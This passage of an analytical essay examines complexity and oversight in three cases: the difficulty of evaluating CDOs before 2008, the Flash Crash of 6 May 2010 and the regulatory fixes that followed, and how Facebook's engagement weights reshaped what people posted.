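| Pages in the prospectus of a mortgage-backed security | 200 |
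| Mortgage-backed securities in a CDO | 150 |
| Pages in a CDO's prospectus | 300 |
| CDO tranches in a CDO-squared | 125 |
| Pages in a CDO-squared's prospectus | 300 |

An investor in a CDO would have to read its 300-page prospectus and a 200-page prospectus for each of the 150 securities inside it, a total of 30,300 pages. For a CDO-squared, Haldane put the total at 1,125,000,300 pages.

That number comes from 200 × 150 × 300 × 125, plus 300 for the top prospectus. The formula multiplies by the 300 pages of each CDO's prospectus when it should add them to the pages for the CDO's underlying securities. With that corrected, each of the 125 CDOs requires 30,300 pages, and the total is 300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800, so the popular figure is about 300 times too high. At 300 pages a day, the corrected total would take about 35 years to read, and the billion-page version more than 10,000. Haldane's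 point still holds, since no investor has 35 years to spend reading.

Even 3.8 million is an upper limit, because it assumes that no two CDOs hold the same security. Haldane's figures imply up to 93,750,000 mortgages under one CDO-squared, if none appears twice. Hardie and MacKenzie describe 19.6 million as approaching half of all the mortgages in the United States, so the country had far fewer than 93,750,000. Many loans must therefore have appeared repeatedly, which would shorten the reading but also leave the investor much less diversified than the structure seemed to offer.

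### What it cost to look

Professionals used a program called Intex rather than working mainly from prospectuses. It held each deal's payment rules in a file and calculated what a tranche would receive under chosen assumptions about defaults and interest rates. One bank paid $1.5 million a year for it. Anyone who bought the software and had the staff to use it could therefore, in principle, get the information needed to value a CDO.

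A bank's own servers could calculate one scenario for a mortgage-backed security in under ten seconds. A rough price needed about 100,000 scenarios, which would take one computer less than twelve days and a thousand computers well under an hour. Calculating one scenario for a CDO from the underlying loans took hours and might run overnight. At eight hours per scenario, 100,000 scenarios would take one computer 91 years, or a thousand computers 33 days if they shared the work perfectly. Banks had to value their trading positions daily. Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees typically ran a base case and a few bad ones, perhaps only three.

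In some deals, two managers each agreed to buy a tranche of the other's CDO, so the value of each CDO depended on the value of the other. Interviewees called these arrangements "circles", and one said they made evaluation completely intractable.

Hardie and MacKenzie compared three real deals, taking the best-paid AAA tranche of each and assuming an investment of $100 million with borrowed money.

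| | Mortgage-backed security | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over the cost of borrowing | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Yearly return | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Underlying mortgages | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Return per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

Repackaging cannot increase what borrowers pay, so each round offered investors a better margin only by adding complexity, and there was less money to examine each loan. The paper concludes that a proper analysis of a CDO could never have paid for itself. That seems right for one investor assessing one deal, but too strong for the market as a whole, because a study of one mortgage pool is useful to investors in every CDO that holds a piece of it. A shared service might have spread the cost. The rating agencies looked like such a service, but none of them analysed CDOs from the loans up, and Moody's reportedly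 did not even subscribe to Intex.

The agencies and most investors treated each tranche as if it were a company's bond. They inferred its chance of default from its rating and assumed a correlation between tranches, on a scale where 0 means their defaults are unconnected and 1 means they always default together. The agencies used about 0.3. According to one interviewee, people in the market widely understood that this was far too low, but disagreed on whether the right figure was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8.

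### Hiding bad loans in a public list

Arora and colleagues asked whether a buyer could still go wrong if everyone used the correct model and could see every transaction. They found that a seller who privately knows which loans are bad can distribute them among many CDOs so that no realistic buyer could detect it. Cryptography depends on a similar asymmetry. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors is harder, and for numbers with many hundreds of digits nobody knows a practical method.

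In their model, a bank sorts its loans into classes by traits like location and credit score. Loans in a good class default half the time, independently of loans in other classes. A few classes are *lemons*, whose loans always default, and only the bank knows which. Each CDO combines loans from many classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of them default.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of 100 loans each, and makes 1,000 CDOs that each contain 100 loans and fail if more than 65 default. If none of the classes are lemons, meaning classes of bad loans, about one CDO in 1,100 fails. If 50 classes are lemons and the bank spreads their loans evenly, each CDO contains five bad loans and about 0.4 per cent of the CDOs fail, or four in total. If the bank instead packs 30 bad loans into each of 166 CDOs, about 45 per cent of those fail, or roughly 75, even though the loans are almost exactly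 the same.

A buyer can see which classes went into which CDO. This information can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each class and each CDO, and a line between them wherever the CDO holds a loan from the class. The 50 lemon classes and the 166 rigged CDOs have unusually many lines between them. But the buyer does not know which 50 classes to examine, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose them. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check them all and would be safe from the seller's rigging.

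An example this small would not fool a competent analyst, who could skip most of that search because two lemon classes would appear together in about 59 CDOs, compared with about ten by chance. The result concerns much larger portfolios with fainter patches. It assumes that no efficient method can distinguish a random network from one with such a patch planted in it, which is known as the *planted dense subgraph* problem. This assumption is unproven and more specialised than the conjecture that P does not equal NP, but other researchers have trusted it enough to base an encryption system on it. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023) adds some support by proving limits on what one powerful family of algorithms can do with a closely related problem.

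Arora and colleagues do not show that any bank rigged its CDOs in this way. They say historical data may never settle whether one did, because in some versions of the model a buyer could not prove tampering even after the losses. The result also does not make every CDO impossible to price, since the danger comes from the seller's freedom to choose which loans go into which CDO. They describe designs that resist tampering in their simple setting. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, a later paper, extends this work with patterns for assigning loans that leave a seller little to gain from placing the bad ones strategically.

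Their model probably explains only a small part of what happened in 2008. The rating agencies' simulations were less demanding than a search for a planted patch, so a seller did not need to hide one that well. Hardie and MacKenzie point out that banks which owned mortgage lenders, and so should have known most about the loans, lost heavily on AAA tranches of CDOs they had built themselves. The result is still important for oversight in general because it holds even when every trade is on a public exchange. A regulator could require and receive full disclosure and still be unable to find what matters. In such cases, a rule about how sellers may assemble a product can work even though disclosure does not.

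### What one counterparty owes

When Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, other banks needed to know how much it owed them. Many of their contracts with Lehman were *credit default swaps*, in which one party pays a regular premium and the other promises compensation if a named borrower defaults. Haldane said the market for these swaps froze because people believed Lehman was party to about $5 trillion of them, and he put its gross exposure at around eight times its balance sheet.

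He compared this with a net payout of only about $5 billion. The comparison is less striking than it looks, because that sum matches the payout on swaps that insured against Lehman's own default. The contracts Lehman had itself signed were a different and much larger set. Still, gross figures greatly overstate what a party can lose, because many contracts cancel each other out.

Suppose that a bank has two contracts with Lehman's London company, one worth $80 million to the bank and the other worth $50 million to Lehman. It has a third contract, worth $40 million to Lehman, with a Lehman company in New York. Adding everything up suggests that the bank owes Lehman $10 million and has nothing to worry about. But a netting agreement usually covers only contracts with one legal entity. The bank can set the London contracts against each other, leaving it owed $30 million, and must still pay New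 York its $40 million in full. If the London agreement turns out to be unenforceable, the bank is owed $80 million. As a formula,

exposure = Σ max(0, net value of contracts − collateral held)

where the sum runs over separate netting agreements. To calculate it, the bank needs the current value of every contract, the exact company on the other side, the legal terms and the collateral, and different departments usually keep each of these.

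In 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum for bank supervisors from several large economies, reported in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* that inadequate and often fragmented computer systems had made it harder for firms to identify and measure their risks. The group then pressed firms to report their largest counterparty exposures regularly. In January 2014, more than five years after Lehman failed, it said the banks' progress still fell short of supervisors' expectations and of the industry's own idea of good practice.

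A bank also needs to know who its counterparty depends on. Haldane described simulations by Bank of England colleagues in which a bank buys default insurance from a second bank with its own counterparties. They measured uncertainty by the range of reasonable prices for the insurance. With a 10 per cent chance of counterparties defaulting and little doubt about how they were linked, the range was 0.18 percentage points for two counterparties and 0.02 for fifty, because the risks averaged out. With great doubt about the links, the range instead widened from 0.27 to 0.87 percentage points. Market participants who were reassured by a wide network in calm years could therefore have had good reason to fear the same network in September 2008.

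### A rule about knowing your own positions

In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and regulators agree international standards, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of its fourteen principles apply to banks and three to supervisors. Under the principles for banks, the board is responsible for the bank's risk data, and risk totals should be complete, accurate, largely automated and produced quickly enough to use in a crisis. The banks that regulators then considered most important to the global system had until January 2016 to comply.

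The *Legal Entity Identifier* is a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity and is the same in every bank and country. Without it, one trading desk may record a client under its full legal name and another under an abbreviation, and a computer will treat them as two clients. G20 governments backed the scheme after the crisis, and a foundation has managed it since 2014. The code makes the bank in the Lehman example less likely to confuse the London entity with the New York one. It does not show what the contracts are worth or whether a netting agreement will hold up in court.

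Compliance with BCBS 239 has been poor, even though most outsiders would assume that banks already did what it requires. In November 2023, almost eight years after the deadline, the Basel Committee reported that only 2 of the 31 banks it reviewed complied fully with every principle, and that no principle was fully met by all of them. A bank can fall short because one region's reports arrive late or because staff correct some figures by hand, and supervisors in different countries may grade differently, so the result does not show that the other 29 banks had no idea what they owned.

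Part of the explanation is technical. A bank has to calculate its exposure from contracts in many systems, rather than look up a stored figure. Separate desks bought some of these systems for their own purposes, and others came with mergers. The bank cannot stop trading while it replaces them, and new products and acquisitions keep adding incompatible records.

Incentives probably explain as much. A trading desk pays for changing its system and puts up with the disruption, while the benefit goes to the whole bank, mostly in a crisis that may be a decade away. Walmart could give its suppliers a deadline for entering their records, but a bank's directors have to impose one on the departments that earn its profits. Fines from regulators can come too late to be a strong deterrent. In 2020, thirteen years after Citigroup had spent months calculating one number, a regulator fined its main bank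 $400 million over failings that included its data governance. In 2024 US regulators fined the group about $136 million more for making too little progress.

### Whether the bankers saw enough

A rival account holds that blaming complexity is too kind, because people in the industry saw what was happening and were earning too much to stop. There is good evidence for this. The Senate subcommittee found that analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's knew about lax lending, poor loans and rising mortgage fraud for years before the crisis, and that accurate ratings would have cut the agencies' profits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs let a hedge fund that was betting against a CDO called Abacus help choose its contents. The buyers lost almost $1 billion within months. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2016), in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*,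 also find that sellers had better information than buyers, partly because some sellers owned other businesses in the mortgage chain.

The usual reply is that the greatest losses fell on firms such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had built CDOs and kept the supposedly safest tranches, and that they would have sold those tranches if they had known they were bad. This is a strong argument against deliberate fraud by whole banks, but a weaker one against the rival account, because the people who collected bonuses on volume mostly did not bear the losses. Deutsche Bank profited from bets against mortgages and still lost about $4.5 billion on its mortgage investments overall, so different parts of one bank could hold opposite views at the same time.

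An analyst could see that lending standards were falling without being able to say how much of a bank's capital depended on them. The falling standards were enough to justify slowing down, and the pay structure helps to explain why so few did. Working out how much capital depended on those standards would have taken the totals that Citigroup needed months to produce. BCBS 239 addresses only the difficulty of producing such totals, and a bank that complied with every principle could still choose to ignore them.

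Supervisors had less to gain from volume, but they also failed to look. When US regulators warned banks about complex structured products, they left out mortgage-backed securities and CDOs because, the FCIC reports, they thought the risks were relatively straightforward and well understood. Questioning that view did not require reading millions of pages. The most important assumption was how likely the tranches were to fail together, and a small team at one rating agency tested it using a method that drew on the underlying mortgages. They found correlations of around 0.8, while the agencies were using 0.3. The finding did not influence the agency's ratings. One team member told Hardie and MacKenzie that they had done the work out of "intellectual curiosity" and that CDOs were not their responsibility.

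## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes, whereas the trouble with CDOs had built up over years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

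Two regulators shared responsibility for the markets involved, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. The most important future that afternoon was the *E-mini*, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each E-mini was worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000, and traded only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, because the seller gains when the index drops.

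### A sale tied to trading volume

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a later reconstruction by staff of the two regulators, does not name the company, but news reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager based in Kansas.

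This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because a large seller does not want to overwhelm the buyers and trading volume is a convenient guide to how many there are. But the company had been more careful in an earlier sale of similar size, when it combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole sale on 6 May.

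The early buyers included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold a large position for long. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied records of every E-mini trade that day and identified 16 such accounts among 15,422. Together, the 16 rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They bought about 3,000 in the first ten minutes, and then some of them began to sell aggressively.

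Meanwhile, other traders bought the falling E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the E-minis and SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, each fell by about 3 per cent, according to FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

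At that moment the CME's system automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. It had fallen by 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

Selling continued after the price began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues classed as *fundamental sellers* the larger accounts that sold substantially more than they bought over the day. These accounts sold a net 83,599 contracts during the fall and 110,177 during the recovery. The large seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so while prices were rising. Net purchases by the corresponding group of buyers rose more than net sales did, from 49,665 contracts during the fall to 110,369 during the recovery.

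### Shares for a cent

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Firms that were normally ready to buy had switched off their trading programs while they checked what was happening, so sell orders found few real buyers. Some orders were filled at *stub quotes*, prices far from the market price that trading firms posted only because they had to quote something. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had traded at around $40 that afternoon, sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading resumed.

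The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and Procter & Gamble under its own rule for falling shares. According to CME Group's account, brokers' orders then went to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers and did not necessarily follow the same rule. Orders could not bypass the E-mini pause in this way, because every E-mini trade went through one system.

After the close, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price at or before 2:40. If a share had last traded at $40, they cancelled a sale at $16 but let one at $17 stand. The SEC initially counted cancelled trades in 286 securities. According to the final report, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were beyond the limit.

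The exchanges quickly needed a cut-off for cancelling trades, but choosing it afterwards was unfair to people just inside it. It may also make traders less willing to buy in the next crash, when buying would help to stop the fall, because the exchange might cancel their purchases that evening.

### How selling could feed on volume

The economist Donald Marron treated the sale as a case of positive feedback in his blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The program sold more when volume rose, and its own sales helped to raise the volume. A small model makes the loop easier to see. Let Vₜ be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and B the number that people would have traded anyway. The program sells 0.09Vₜ₋₁. Suppose that each contract it sells sets off k further trades, as buyers pass the contract on. Then

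Vₜ = B + 0.09(1 + k)Vₜ₋₁

As with the two booksellers, the result depends on a multiplier, here 0.09(1 + k). If it is below 1, volume settles at B divided by 1 − 0.09(1 + k). Once k reaches 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.1, volume grows without limit. The table assumes that the base and starting volumes are both 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Further trades per contract (k) | Multiplier | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells its last contract in minute |
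|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 10,989 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 21,739 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 13 |
| 11 | 1.08 | no limit | 11 |

With the same instruction, the sale takes more than an hour if nobody reacts and 11 minutes if each contract sold sets off 11 more trades (k = 11). The company had therefore let other people's programs determine the speed of a $4.1 billion sale. A program that sold a fixed 1,000 contracts a minute would have avoided the loop. Even with k at 11, volume would have risen to 22,000 contracts a minute and stayed there. Lowering the 9 per cent to 3 per cent would also have helped, because it raises the critical value of k to about 32. The company could have done either without knowing k.

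The model is a considerable simplification. Nobody measured k, which surely changed from minute to minute, and much of the extra trading had other causes. The model also leaves out prices, which need not crash when volume surges if there are enough buyers. The surge also does not show that the market passed the critical point. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. In the model, a k of about 8.7, which is still below the threshold, would eventually produce an eightfold rise.

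### Who or what was to blame

The regulators described a large sale in a nervous market, made worse by the reactions of other programs. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The CME objected to the focus on the large sale. It argued that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge, that the market's mood was clear before the sale began, and that the orders made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. Waddell & Reed had made a similar defence in May, saying it believed the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily (quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*).

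Net sales are a better measure of the program's role than total volume, which traders had inflated by passing contracts back and forth. Assuming that the program's account belonged to the fundamental sellers, the 35,000 contracts it sold during the fall made up about 42 per cent of that group's net sales, far more than its 1.3 per cent share of total volume. The CME still had a point, because other sellers accounted for the rest and the program sold its last 40,000 contracts into a rising market. However, the CME also had an interest in the answer, since the crash had begun on its exchange.

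Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency trading, which many people blamed for the crash, made it worse but did not cause it. They found almost no statistical difference between how high-frequency traders managed their holdings as prices fell and how they had managed them on the three previous days. With the dates and prices removed from charts of those holdings, they wrote, a reader could not pick out the day of the crash. The programs were working as usual, but their usual behaviour was harmful in an unusual market.

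In a hypothetical example from the paper, buyers' orders for only 100 contracts remain at an index price of 1,000.00. The fast programs sell into those orders before anyone else can and immediately offer to buy at 999.75, one price step lower. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back and gain $12.50 on each, or $1,250 in all. If it stops, they can usually get out without a loss. On the three days before the crash, the traders using these programs made about 34 per cent of all sales into waiting orders, but about 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop. On 6 May the figures were 26 and 39 per cent.

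In calm conditions this only speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds. But slower *market makers*, who earn their living by standing ready to buy and sell, lose money each time. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that market makers respond by holding fewer contracts, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large sale. This last step is the least certain, because the researchers could not estimate the cost to market makers after the CFTC closed academic access to the data when their first results appeared. Their paper also does not independently confirm the regulators' report, which drew on an early version of the paper.

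In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. They alleged that on the day of the crash his orders at times made up more than a fifth of all visible offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

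His guilt doesn't settle what caused the crash. According to the authorities, he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, before the worst minutes, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. His false offers to sell could still have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, so he may well have contributed a little. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found him because their data covered only completed trades, and a spoofer's most important orders never become trades.

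### Five months to explain 36 minutes

Regulators quickly found the large seller. According to NBC5, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler told Congress the following Tuesday that one sale had made up about 9 per cent of E-mini volume during the fall, and did not suggest that the seller had done anything wrong. On 18 May the regulators published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which described reconstructing a few hours' trading as an enormous task. The full report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

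In the meantime, people blamed movements in the yen, a hedge fund's purchase of options, delays in price data, and firms that flooded the exchanges with quotes to slow their rivals. Traders had to keep working without knowing which explanation was right, or whether another crash could happen the next day.

The regulators faced a different problem in each market. For E-minis, they had a record of every trade, with the time and both account numbers, so they knew what each account had done. They still had to work out how thousands of accounts had affected one another, which is the problem of an unforeseen interaction. Share trading was spread over many exchanges, and the regulators had no single database that tracked an order from a customer through a broker to a trade. Better records would have shortened the investigation, but the market was too tightly coupled for anyone to use them during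 the crash.

### Price bands and trading halts

The five-second pause worked even though nobody knew what had caused the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by a coordinated reopening, because a pause stops traders from racing one another and gives buyers time to return. It is hard to be sure how much the 2010 pause helped. Prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers and might have turned anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that the pause contributed.

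US exchanges already had a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts the whole market after a large fall. It was not triggered on 6 May because it required a 10 per cent drop in the Dow, which was down by just over 9 per cent at its lowest. Regulators later switched to the broader S&P 500 and lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent. A fall of 7 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

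In 2013 exchanges began to introduce price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. Under this rule, Accenture's share price could not have fallen from around $40 to a cent in a few minutes.

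On 24 August 2015, worries about China sent US shares down sharply at the opening, and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, according to the SEC. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and themselves trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this safely that morning because some of the shares had not started trading and many funds kept stopping and starting, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The bands prevented trades at a cent, but the pauses probably made the gap harder to close. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause.

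In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, triggering a market-wide halt each time. Trading resumed in an orderly way, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. Prices could still fall further after a halt. On 16 March the index reached the first threshold almost as soon as trading opened and closed about 12 per cent lower. This does not mean the halt failed, because the news was bad and a halt should not keep prices from reflecting it. The 2010 crash was not repeated, though nobody can say what would have happened without the halts.

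China had a worse experience with the breaker it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. The thresholds were so close that once the market reached the first, traders had reason to rush to sell before it reached the second. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. Designers can create a trading halt without knowing why prices are falling, but they still need some idea of how people will behave when they expect one.

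### A record of every order

Regulators also wanted to reconstruct events much faster. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database that would track every order for US shares and options from origin to execution or cancellation. When the plan received final approval in 2016, SEC commissioner Kara Stein called it a potential "Hubble Telescope" for the markets, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

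The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges missed the first deadline for sending data and later replaced the contractor building the system, so brokers did not start reporting until 2020, a decade after the crash.

The system's cost also grew well beyond the plan. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) gives the 2016 estimate as $55.8 million a year and the 2025 budget as over $248 million, about four and a half times as much. Commissioner Mark Uyeda refused to support a new way of funding the system that the SEC approved in 2023. In *Statement On Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model* (2023), he cited a letter showing that operating costs had risen by 73.2, 27.3 and 27.0 per cent in three successive years, a total increase of 180 per cent. He also warned that investors would pay much of the bill.

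The 2023 arrangement divided the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The exchanges could pass their third on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged this in court, and in July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck the arrangement down. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the court did so mainly because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges shift their costs. The ruling left the database running. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that still divides costs into thirds.

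Privacy was the other main objection. The original design required customers' names, addresses, years of birth and Social Security numbers, to connect trades with the people behind them. Critics saw this as government surveillance and the data as an obvious target for hackers. *Project 2025*, a conservative policy programme to which the current SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, contributed, called for abolishing the system. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the system to stop collecting these details. Each customer still has a code, and a regulator can ask the broker whose it is. This seems a sensible compromise, since a regulator reconstructing a crash needs to know which orders came from the same customer before it needs the customer's name.

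On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) instead of abolishing it, an option it had considered earlier (SEC, 2026). The agency would pay its own costs of running the system with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would report directly to the agency or a body it appoints. Katten's *Letting the CAT in*, a law firm's analysis, attributes the change partly to the difficulty of running a database with 29 owners. By then, changes to the CAT plan had cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027. Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT* reports that Atkins said in August that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027.

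The database has proved useful for finding misconduct, including in an SEC case against an alleged $47 million scheme of front-running, or profiting from advance knowledge of someone else's order. It would have been less useful in 2010 because it covers shares and options, while the 75,000 contracts and Sarao's false orders were all in futures, which the CFTC regulates. It could still have shown which brokers' orders hit the stub quotes, probably much sooner than the regulators managed. The November proposal keeps substantially the same reporting requirements, so anyone investigating a similar crash would still have to combine the records of two regulators.

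## Facebook's ranking formula and its data records

Facebook's operator, called Meta since 2021, did not foresee how a new ranking formula would change what people posted, and its engineers could not tell a court where it kept all the data it held on a user. This happened even though the company runs Facebook alone, writes the software, employs the engineers and can log every click. The US stock market of 2010, by contrast, had many operators and no common record of orders.

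### The switch to meaningful social interactions

Facebook's News Feed is a personal, constantly updated list of posts from friends, groups, publishers and advertisers. In 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Metz, writing for CNN Business from internal documents, reports that the company quickly decided that December to rank posts by a new metric, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI). A data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal memos.

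Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in January in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018). He wrote that Facebook would favour posts that start conversations by predicting which ones each user might want to interact with. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more value from it.

The metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment or reshare. Reactions earned more than likes because staff took them as a sign of a greater emotional impression, as Nieman Lab (2021) explains. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A score of this kind for one viewer is roughly

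expected points = Σ (points for an action) × (predicted chance of it) × (multiplier)

The actual ranking used many other signals as well. The table scores two invented posts, each shown to 1,000 people, without multipliers.

| Action | Points each | Holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
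| Substantial comment | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Reshare with text | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total actions** | | 106 | 52 |
| **Total points** | | 180 | 520 |

The photo gets twice as many responses, but the attack scores almost three times as many points. A comment calling the attack a disgrace gets the same 30 points as one that praises it. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, learned this when its list of things that white people say drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of those comments had counted as substantial, they would have scored as many points as 480,000 likes.

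The new ranking partly achieved what managers wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users surveyed that summer felt their feeds had become worse, and company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage.

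In April 2019 two of these researchers reported what European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had shifted their policies towards whatever did well on Facebook.

The people making these complaints had reasons to blame Facebook. Parties could use it to excuse their own nasty posts, and BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. Still, parties in several countries described the same pressure, which is what the point weights would create. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise over 15 months in the proportion of insults and threats on Spanish political pages. That is much weaker evidence, because the period began in autumn 2017, before the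 formula changed, with clashes over Catalan independence.

### Why one weight had such wide effects

Companies like Facebook usually test a new ranking by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. This measures how readers respond to a reordered feed, but it is poor at measuring how authors change their posts when the ranking favors different ones. A Polish political party, for example, writes the same posts for all its followers. It has little reason to change them while only a few followers have the new ranking, and if it does, both groups see the new posts. Most of the parties' shift toward outrage could therefore happen only after the launch.

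Reshares made the effects harder to predict. One part of the formula, *downstream MSI*, raised a post in the feed if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Suppose that each viewer produces s points and passes the post to r further viewers on average, who behave in the same way. The expected points from one viewer and everyone after them are

s(1 + r + r² + …) = s / (1 − r)

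as long as r is below 1. In the table, 1,000 viewers reshare the attack 12 times. If each reshare reaches 50 people, r is 0.6 and the attack is worth 1,300 points instead of 520. Nobody reshares the photo, so it stays at 180. A higher score also puts the attack nearer the top of other people's feeds. If each reshare then reaches 70 people, r rises to 0.84 and the total to 3,250. A 40 per cent increase in reach has multiplied the score by two and a half. A team that raised the weight on reshares would have needed to know r for each kind of post, and r itself depended on the ranking.

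Lowering one weight can do less than expected for similar reasons. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook had cut emoji reactions to between zero and two points by September 2020. With hearts at two points and angry faces at zero, the photo in the table scores 168 and the attack still scores 420, because most of the attack's points come from comments. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that reducing the value of the angry face to zero had no effect on engagement, so Facebook could probably have made the cut sooner.

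### What staff knew and managers decided

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Wall Street Journal that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. That may well have been true in January 2018, but not over the next two years. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. By November 2019 an internal study, quoted by Canal Meio, had found that angry, laughing and surprised reactions were more common on political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts than on other political and health content.

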